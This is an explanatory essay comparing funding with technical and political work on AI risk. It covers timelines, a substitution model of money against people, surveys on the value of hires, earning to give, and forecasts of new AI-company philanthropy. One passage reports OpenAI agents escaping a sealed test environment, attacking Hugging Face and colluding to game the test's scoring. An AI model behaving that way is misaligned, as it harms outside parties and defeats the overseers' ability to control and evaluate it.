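# Money compared with technical and political work in reducing AI risk before transformative AI

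## Money, skill and influence as ways to reduce AI risk

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think AI could do lasting harm to humanity. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. Their mean estimate was about 18%, and their median 10%, for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Only a tenth of the people invited replied, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

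People who want to lower this risk can fund other people's work on it or do direct work themselves. Direct work can be technical or political. Technical work is research and engineering to make AI systems safe or to test whether they are. Political work aims to change what governments do about AI, by designing policy, lobbying, campaigning or taking government jobs.

Money can improve AI safety only once someone spends it on things like salaries, computing time or campaign advertisements. Doing so takes time, and people disagree about how much time remains before transformative AI.

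### Transformative AI and timelines

The event that people in this field plan around is the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways:

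- It can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to drive a change of this size.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

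Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence". AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people in nearly every domain. A system that excelled at scientific research and little else would be neither, but it could still be transformative.

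Readers tended to underestimate the scale of change that "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much milder change. His charts of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history show a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition is still hard to apply in advance. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that Karnofsky's examples leave it unclear how advances in AI would cause a change on that scale.

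Forecasters therefore often date transformative AI from the full automation of AI research, which is easier to recognise. At that point AI systems can do all the work of producing better AI systems, and progress might become very fast. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares three scenarios in which full automation comes by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

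Forecasts of this kind are called "timelines", and a person with short timelines expects transformative AI within a few years. Timelines affect which projects are worth doing. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, the world looks much as it does today. Governments have adopted little AI, there is no binding international agreement on transformative AI, and a project that needs five years to produce results doesn't have enough time. Teaching secondary-school students about AI risk might be worthwhile if transformative AI arrives in 2045, but it is close to worthless if it arrives in 2027.

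### What forecasters said in late 2026

By late 2026 AI was ahead of most predictions. By October it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey had not expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Most forecasters expected this figure to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it did so in April. In November METR's researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming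 harder to measure.

The evidence that most changed forecasters' views came from inside a company. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

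Forecasts based on this evidence now give very short timelines. The AI Futures Project, a small group, revises its dates several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed little. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report of 5 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

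Company leaders have also shortened their forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

Other forecasters still expect this to take decades. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It asked when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened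 before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Some of this gap comes from the wording. The panel's milestone covers every desk job, but AI could automate its own research, and so perhaps become transformative, while still failing at many of those jobs. Wording also made a large difference in the AI Impacts survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The survey report could not fully explain why such similar questions produced dates 56 years apart, and the difference is a good reason not to rely on any single date.

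The forecasts with longer timelines are also older, and they come from groups that have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But most of those predictions concerned test scores and company revenue. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment, which are the kind of effects that "transformative" refers to.

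The short forecasts also have a weakness, because they rely heavily on one report whose key evidence is secret. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the report as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but as only moderate evidence that runaway progress would follow. AI systems doing research, like human researchers, need computing power for their experiments and may run short of it. In that case, some years could pass between the automation of AI research and the transformation of the world.

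All of this leaves the timing of transformative AI uncertain, but it makes arrival within a few years likely enough that careful donors and researchers have to plan for it, even if they think it probably won't happen that soon.

### What money, skill and influence can do

Money can pay for organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities. A funder could give a few engineers enough for two years of salaries and computing time to set one up. METR is an organisation of this kind. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After comparing Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with internal data, METR was able to say publicly that the report understated how fast progress had become. Donations alone were not enough for this, because METR also needed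 Anthropic to give it access.

Skilled researchers can find flaws that others have missed. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and get around it. A developer needs such findings before it can correct the behaviour, and few people can produce them.

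Influence is the ability to change what governments and companies decide, and people unknown to the public often have it. In October 2025, Senator Josh Hawley was reportedly circulating a draft bill on AI companions, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Legislators usually leave much of the drafting to their aides. An aide who understands the technology can decide which systems a bill covers and what their makers must disclose, and a few well-chosen lines may bind a whole industry. But those lines may also never become law. Transformer also reported that supporters of a push in Congress to override state AI laws had failed to find even 50 Senate votes for a moratorium.

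Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. Staff of AI companies have become a second source of funding as their shares have risen in value. Governments pay for testing bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. AI companies pay for their own safety teams and give some outside testers free use of their models.

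The people who do the work are just as scattered. Technical researchers work at AI companies, universities and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research. Think tanks, campaign groups, civil servants and legislative staff do the political work.

### Three readings of the question

The question of whether money, technical work or political work matters most can be understood in at least three ways. The first is about total value, or which resource would do the most damage if all of it were lost. The second is about marginal value, or which resource would do the most good if one more unit were added to what is already there. The third is about which resource a particular person should supply, given their skills and salary.

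An invented example shows how the answers can differ. An institute has 20 skilled testers and a budget of $20 million, and it completes 20 tests of AI models a year. If all its donors left, it would close and complete none. If all its testers left, it could use the budget to hire less skilled ones and still complete eight. Money therefore matters more in total here, because all 20 tests depend on it, while only 12 depend on having these testers.

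Another $1 million a year would buy the institute enough computing time for an extra quarter of a test. Another skilled tester, whom the institute can pay out of its existing budget, would complete one extra test a year. At the margin, the tester adds four times as much testing as the $1 million.

A banker could either give the institute $1 million a year or spend three years retraining as a tester. If transformative AI is two years away, the banker should give, even though the institute needs testers more than money, because the gifts would pay for half a test and the banker would not finish retraining in time to run any. If it is ten years away, the banker should retrain, because seven years of testing would produce more than the two and a half tests that ten years of gifts would buy.

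Advice to individuals often depends on which work is open to them. The essay *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* makes a case for earning to give, which means taking well-paid work to donate much of the income, but only for readers with no clear path into AI safety research or policy. It recommends that readers who have such a path take it.

Two people with similar backgrounds can also reach different conclusions about how they can best contribute. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said in interviews that he would leave if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

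Most of the current dispute is about how much additional money or additional people would achieve. Forethought, which takes one of the two main positions, argues that on short timelines the shortage will probably be of talent rather than funding, because nobody could start projects and train researchers fast enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well. On this view, people who are ready for direct work should focus on scenarios with short timelines, while funders can do more in scenarios with longer ones.

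Others disagree, arguing that funders no longer have to wait for new people before spending more, because political campaigns and AI labour (work done by AI systems and paid for as computing power or usage fees) can both take in very large sums at once. They want funders to spend much more and much sooner, including on very large grants for automated safety research.

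## How to compare a dollar with a year of work

This dispute depends on how well money can substitute for skilled people. Economists' standard formula for this kind of question, the constant-elasticity production function, shows how much the answer matters.

### A formula for money and people

Suppose that work on AI risk needs only money and skilled people, and that together they lower the risk by an amount R each year:

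R = (a·M^ρ + b·T^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- M is the money the field spends in a year, and T is the number of skilled people working in it.
- a and b are positive weights that set how much money and people each contribute.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Its highest possible value is 1, where a person is always worth the same number of dollars, however much money there is. The further ρ falls below 1, the more money and people need each other. At very low values they work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

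To find what one more dollar adds, differentiate R with respect to M. Doing the same for T gives what one more person adds. Dividing the first result by the second leaves a short expression for the value of a dollar relative to a person:

(a/b) × (T/M)^(1−ρ)

A dollar therefore loses value relative to a person whenever money grows faster than the number of people, and ρ determines how quickly. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). At an elasticity of 2, money per person has to rise by about 2% to make a person worth 1% more in dollars. At an elasticity of 0.5, it has to rise by only about 0.5%.

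Suppose a field spends $1 billion a year and has 2,000 skilled people, and money and people have equal weight, so one more person for a year is worth as much as another $500,000. If the money then grows to $10 billion while the number of people stays the same, the value of a dollar relative to a year of work falls by a factor of 10^(1−ρ). With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the factor is 10², or 100. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the factor is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

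| After money grows tenfold | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one more person for a year | $50 million | $1.6 million |
| Risk reduction, compared with before | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| Further gain from doubling the money again | 5% | 73% |
| Further gain from doubling the people instead | 83% | 21% |

At the lower elasticity, more money without more people could at most double the original risk reduction. Forethought's position resembles this case, while people who want much faster spending expect a result closer to the right-hand column. But even in that column, a skilled person's work becomes three times as valuable in dollars, so new money raises the value of direct work in both cases.

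The formula implies that doubling both money and people would double the results. In practice, the field does its best projects first, so the results would less than double. Correcting for this lowers the value of a dollar and of a person by the same proportion, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

Other omissions do affect the comparison, including the time it takes to train new people. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that recruits need time to orient themselves before they can do useful work, and that organisations ideally need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies. Donors can turn money into skilled people fairly well over ten years, but mostly can't over one. Short timelines therefore lower the elasticity, unless AI labour turns out to be a good substitute for human researchers.

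T also counts everyone equally, although people differ greatly in how much they produce. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, adjusts for this using data from Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of academics wrote about 15% of the publications. He counts a new graduate as 0.3 of an average researcher for the first two years and 0.7 for the next two. A student who graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives would then contribute about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work.

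Finally, more money and more people can increase risk, although in the formula they always reduce it. In the discussion of Hazem's article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that worthless research does harm because it distracts people, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. Michael Dickens added that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If they are right, adding money or people to the wrong project is worse than adding nothing, and which project a person supports matters more than whether they give it money or labour.

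### What employers said a hire was worth

One way to compare the value of money and people is to ask employers. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, surveyed organisations several times in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money. The surveys are old, few of the organisations worked mainly on AI, and they had far less money available to them than AI safety organisations have today. But people still quote the results, and the mistakes in the method are instructive.

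In the first attempt at this comparison, in August 2016, 16 organisations were asked how much in donations would make them indifferent between hiring their latest recruit and not. The median of the twelve answers was $307,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). The question didn't make clear whether the donation would come once or every year. 80,000 Hours later corrected the median to between $77,000 and $307,000.

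The next survey, reported in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), asked about a fixed period. Its 38 respondents, mostly senior staff, had to imagine that a typical recent hire had not been available to them or anyone else for a further three years, and say how much money would have made up for it. Only 23 or 24 of them answered this part. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a June 2018 survey of 37 people, which asked how much money they would need if such a person had to stop working for anyone for the next three years. Of these, 26 put a price on a junior hire and 27 on a senior one.

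A later survey, the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, tried to improve the question by separating the value of filling a post at all from the value of filling it with the best applicant instead of the second best. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a 2024 meeting of leaders in the movement.

| Survey | What respondents put a price on | Junior hire | Senior hire |
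|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Three years without a recent hire | $250,000 (median) | $1 million (median) |
| 2018 | Three years without a recent hire | $450,000 (median) | $3 million (median) |
| 2024 | Leaving the post empty | $272,222 (mean) | $1.45 million (mean) |
| 2024 | Taking the second-best applicant | $88,737 (mean) | $455,278 (mean) |

In 2018 a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and another tenth at $20 million or more. The mean was $7.4 million, more than twice the median, because nine people answered $10 million or more.

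80,000 Hours soon advised readers not to base career decisions on these numbers. Its article *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) explained that most respondents had thought for only a couple of minutes. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but not how they would adapt or how they might use the money. They may also have forgotten that a departure frees up time for that person's managers.

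The most serious problem is that an organisation might turn down a large donation to keep an employee either because the employee's work is very valuable or because the organisation finds fundraising easy and has little use for more money. In the second case, a donor can give to another organisation instead, so the refusal is poor evidence that working there is better than earning to give.

The question also concerned people who had already been hired. Their employer has already found, tested and trained them, and would have to do all of that again for a new applicant. This partly explains what a reader of 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018) called a paradox, that organisations reported a shortage of talent while many people in the movement couldn't get jobs at them. The organisations had plenty of applicants but were short of a few people with rare combinations of skills. 80,000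 Hours came to think that "talent gap" was a misleading term and that it was better to name the specific skills in short supply. Its surveys were doing so by 2025, when *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported which qualities the heads of AI safety organisations found hardest to find.

The 2024 survey deals with some of these problems, although respondents still found the questions confusing. Its most useful result is that, for both junior and senior posts, the best applicant's advantage over the runner-up was about a third of the value of filling the post. On these figures, anyone who uses the full value of a job to estimate their own contribution would overstate it about threefold.

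80,000 Hours asked 18 people in 2018 how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add particular kinds of people to the movement. The median was $2.5 million both for someone able to do technical AI safety research at a leading organisation and for someone able to get a senior AI-related security job in the US government. The mean was $3.3 million for the researcher and $11.8 million for the government official, which suggests that a few respondents thought such an official might have an extraordinary effect.

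We can't estimate the elasticity from these surveys, because that would require answers to the same question at different ratios of money to people, and the wording changed too often. In the 2017 survey, the median respondent expected to do 28% more good with twice the funding, and 40% more with twice as many applicants of the same quality. These answers reflect the balance between money and people in 2017, and don't show how it would shift if money grew tenfold.

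Some respondents explained why they didn't simply raise salaries. One guessed that paying 50% more would bring in about 10% more recruits but increase total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need raises too. Another said that suitable people "just don't really exist". Xu argues similarly that the overall supply of talent doesn't rise to meet demand as it would in a normal market. This suggests a low elasticity, at least for organisations that want to hire more people of the same kind.

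### Earning to give or working directly

A person choosing between a well-paid job and direct work can make the same comparison on a smaller scale. 80,000 Hours suggests taking everything the organisation would gain from having someone in the post and subtracting their salary, the management time they use and any other costs of hiring. Subtracting the same figure for the person who would otherwise get the job shows how much the first person adds. Philosophers and economists call this an adjustment for replaceability.

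Small differences between applicants can become large ones in this calculation. In an example from 80,000 Hours, also with invented figures, one applicant would produce $150,000 of value a year and another $110,000, and each would take up $100,000 of management time. The first applicant would produce 36% more than the second, but would be worth five times as much to the organisation after management time is subtracted ($50,000 against $10,000).

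A hypothetical software engineer could donate $150,000 a year from her present job. An organisation that tests AI models has offered her a job where her work would be worth $600,000 a year after all costs. The runner-up's work would be worth $400,000, so by taking the job she would add $200,000 a year, more than she could donate. If the runner-up's work were worth $500,000, she would add only $100,000 and should keep her present job and donate.

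Replaceability applies to her present job too. If she leaves it, her successor will probably donate little to AI safety, so the field would lose nearly all of her $150,000. But the runner-up she displaces may find other useful work, and the value of that work would count in favour of her taking the offer.

Her answer also depends on how much other people donate. Suppose that the runner-up's work is worth $500,000, and that money in the field then grows tenfold. Even at an elasticity of 2, the $100,000 of value that she adds would be worth about $316,000 in donations. That is twice what she could give, so she should take the job after all.

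Personal fit affects both options, so the choice depends on how well someone fits one kind of work relative to the other. For example, two friends, Ana and Ben, could each take a research post that has room for only one of them. Ana's research would be worth $300,000 a year and Ben's $250,000, while Ana could donate $200,000 a year and Ben $50,000. Ana is better at both, but together they contribute $450,000 a year if Ben takes the post and Ana donates, against $350,000 the other way round. Ben should do the research because he gives up much less in donations than Ana would, which economists call a comparative advantage.

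The numbers are less certain in real choices. The military officer who wrote *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* in March 2025 thought he could get a finance job paying £250,000 a year. His main alternative was managing operations at a non-profit. One commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, calculated that the officer would have about £110,000 a year left after tax and living costs. Another pointed out that British donors get tax relief on donations, which would let him give about £185,000.

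Abramovitch thought even that kind of sum was too small to matter much. He believed that £110,000 is less than the full cost of one employee at an AI safety organisation, and that AI governance groups would much rather have a very good operations manager than the money. The same amount pays for more work by independent researchers and people changing careers, who have few overheads. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supports such people, estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten years of one person's work. At that rate, £185,000 a year would support at least two people.

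This is close to the original argument for earning to give. The EA Forum's *Earning to give*, citing a 2014 article by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains that a donor should ask whether they can earn enough to pay for at least one charity worker as competent as they are. Often they can, because salaries vary widely between careers and most charity workers are only slightly better than whoever would replace them. The officer passes this test if his donations can pay for a good operations manager, but he fails it, however much he earns, if the people who could do that job are already working elsewhere.

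### The recent debate

The best case for earning to give rests on specialisation. In *Have we forgotten about earning to give*, the blogger Celeste argues that most people should get good at something well paid and let others do the direct work. Her example is a London technology worker who lives on about €45,000 a year. This worker can donate €55,000 from an after-tax income of €100,000, and €155,000 from an income of €200,000, nearly three times as much, because living costs stay the same. A donor can also switch to a better project within weeks, which is harder for a researcher who has spent years learning one subject.

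Celeste makes a partial exception for AI safety because she thinks it needs very good people and that money can't simply meet that need. 80,000 Hours still recommends earning to give for some readers. The basic case on its current page, *Earning to give*, is that someone better suited to a high-paying job than to direct work may contribute more to the same cause by donating.

The strongest recent argument for direct work is that a donor may have only a few years left to earn. Nottingham, replying to Celeste, expects AI to take over the London worker's job in about two to six years, before she has donated $100,000 to $300,000. Meanwhile, early employees of AI companies will have billions to give away. Nottingham concludes that people should earn to give only if they aim for very large sums, for example by founding a company, because a few high earners will provide most of the money.

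In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Kaufman considered drawing on his savings to give before Anthropic employees did. Giving early is good advice for someone who already has money, but the same reasoning is a reason against starting a career in finance now, since most of the donations from that career would arrive after the billions from Anthropic employees.

Celeste replied that she was not convinced AI would transform the economy so soon, and that a technology worker could in any case pay for other people's careers in AI safety. The first point matters more. If Nottingham is right about the dates, even a worker who reaches a salary of €200,000 at once and keeps it for four years could donate little more than €500,000 in total. If most desk jobs survive until 2050, the same worker could donate more than €3 million. Short timelines also reduce the value of direct work,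 because changing careers takes time, but they reduce it much less for someone who already has a job offer.

People in some kinds of direct work are also harder to replace than in others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) describes a field with many junior researchers and few people able to manage them. An experienced manager may be the only strong candidate for a job. A recent graduate who wins a research post may have beaten a dozen others who would have done the work nearly as well, and might do more good by earning money to donate.

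Founders have the fewest rivals, because without them the organisation may not exist. Nottingham thinks that creating a useful job is much more valuable than taking one, and *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* advises readers to join or found new organisations instead of earning to give. In a late 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, listed several organisations that don't yet exist, including one to test whether AI systems pursue hidden goals. He said many of them could get substantial funding, but nobody has come forward to build them.

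## How much money there is and what one more dollar is worth

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown more than a hundredfold since 2017, and most of that growth is very recent. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. By mid-2026, philanthropists had probably given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total.

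According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads research on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

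Grantees will spend some of this money in later years, so $1 billion committed in 2026 won't necessarily fund $1 billion of work that year. For example, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

Companies spend far more on building AI. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. At that rate, it spends as much in three weeks as Coefficient plans to commit in a year.

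The philanthropic totals above leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety work. Company spending is hard to count because the same research can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company does its safety research in-house because of this mixture of public and commercial value.

Most of the philanthropic money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient provided well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety through 2024. Coefficient expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, according to a job notice in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Much of the field therefore depends on the couple's continued interest. Good Ventures has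 already stopped funding some smaller causes that Coefficient used to support.

### A forecast of new money

Much more money may be on its way from people who own parts of AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published an estimate of it. She started with three pools of wealth:

- The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had about $220 billion.
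- Anthropic's seven founders had promised to give away about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's staff could be expected to give about $60 billion.

These add up to $370 billion. Ransohoff then assumed that the owners would give away 10% a year, or $37 billion. The Next Web traces the widely quoted figure of $40 billion a year to her estimate. The estimate covers giving to all causes, so AI safety would get only part of it.

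Ransohoff's figure of $90 billion for the founders is close to what we get from their pledges and shareholdings. Each of the seven founders has promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate by Forbes that each held about 1.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so the founders' combined stake would have been worth about $122 billion, and 80% of that is $97 billion.

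Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 allows a better calculation, because the company had to publish the founders' exact holdings. Tom Brown has the most, at 244 million shares, and the others have between 232 and 243 million each, as iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic* reports. Together they own roughly 1.68 billion shares and have promised to give away about 1.34 billion. The promised shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83, and Pollard (2026) gives the same figure in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. By 4 December the share price had risen about 45%, to roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The promised shares were then worth about $160 billion.

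Staff pledges have also grown, mainly because Anthropic matches them. The company adds three shares for each share a long-serving employee gives, and one for each share a newer employee gives. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for matching, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises an estimate by TechCrunch. TechCrunch put the employees' own pledges at about $23 billion at a share price of about $95, which implies some 240 million shares.

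Since Ransohoff's estimate, Anthropic has also committed nearly 850 million shares, 5% of its total, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The next threshold is $124.50 a share, slightly above the price in early December.

| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At $83 a share | At $120 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $90 billion | $112 billion | $161 billion |
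| Staff pledges and company matching | $60 billion | $66 billion | $95 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Did not exist | $71 billion | $102 billion |
| Total from Anthropic | $150 billion | About $250 billion | About $360 billion |

The first two rows may overlap if founders have pledged some of their shares through the staff scheme. Even so, Anthropic's owners have now promised much more than the May estimate.

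The value of the founders' promise could fall just as quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on the second (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). That drop cut the promise's value by about $31 billion, more than six times as much as philanthropists had ever given to AI safety. In January it had been worth only about $21 billion, based on Fortune's (2026) estimate that each founder had $3.7 billion.

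Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the combined assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. It gives 10% a year as a reasonable guess, but says that both numbers depend on the value of two volatile companies and that the real range is much wider than a single figure suggests.

For AI safety the range is even wider, because nobody knows what share of the donations it will get. If the assets are worth $400 billion, two sets of assumptions, neither of them extreme, give amounts that differ by a factor of 20. If the owners give away 10% a year and a fifth of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $8 billion a year. If they give away 2% a year and a twentieth of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $400 million a year, less than half of what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026.

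### What could stop a pledge from becoming a grant

Employees can't yet sell or give away most of their shares. They could sell 10% of their holdings on listing day and can sell another 35% after the company's first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees must schedule each sale in advance, often by at least 60 days. Pollard reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

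The founders have to wait longer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings from mid-May 2027 at the latest, and the rest by mid-November 2027. They have promised to give away 80%, so they could deliver a little over a third of that in the spring. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, most of the founders' money would become available only weeks before AI research is fully automated.

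Once the shares can be transferred, many donors will probably put them into donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can't take the money back, but can wait years to decide which charities receive it. Employees could therefore fulfil their pledges and collect the company's matching shares before any AI safety organisation receives a dollar.

Some donors may not give at all. Several of Anthropic's early staff, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have signed a separate public pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, but Transformer notes that the pledge isn't legally binding. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and have too many options. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives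 have "actually managed to empty the safe".

There are also reasons to expect this group to be different. Soskis thinks AI donors will feel more urgency than earlier ones because they believe AI could bring both disaster and enormous benefits. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic staff, says they are already giving. The matching scheme encourages this, because a long-serving employee who gives one share directs four to charity. But people have predicted large increases in giving before. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) cites similar excitement about donor-advised funds and the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. It expresses doubt that the new wave will be as transformative as people expect.

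A lot of the money that does arrive will go to other causes. Charities that work on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for it too. The poverty charity GiveDirectly has raised investment to supply more mobile phones, which people need to receive its payments. In July, Coefficient itself raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund might, for example, help workers whose jobs AI makes less secure, and has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. TechCrunch's interviews are more encouraging for AI safety. The employees and institutions it interviewed thought the money was most likely to go to AI safety and to organisations linked to effective altruism.

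The OpenAI Foundation is the best available test of the assumption that these donors will give away 10% a year. On 24 March 2026 it announced $1 billion in grants over the following year (Klein 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*). That is less than 0.5% of Ransohoff's $220 billion, whereas 10% would have been $22 billion.

The foundation also plans to divide this money between health research, "AI resilience", help for workers who lose their jobs, and children's mental health. Only AI resilience is close to AI safety. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads that work, which deals with the new problems that more capable AI creates. If the four areas got equal shares, AI resilience would receive $250 million, about a quarter of Coefficient's AI safety budget. The foundation is new to giving on this scale and may grow quickly,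 but its first year does not support a forecast of 10%.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Non-profits have lost promised money before, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a foundation linked to FTX, had been promising large grants that year to organisations close to effective altruism.

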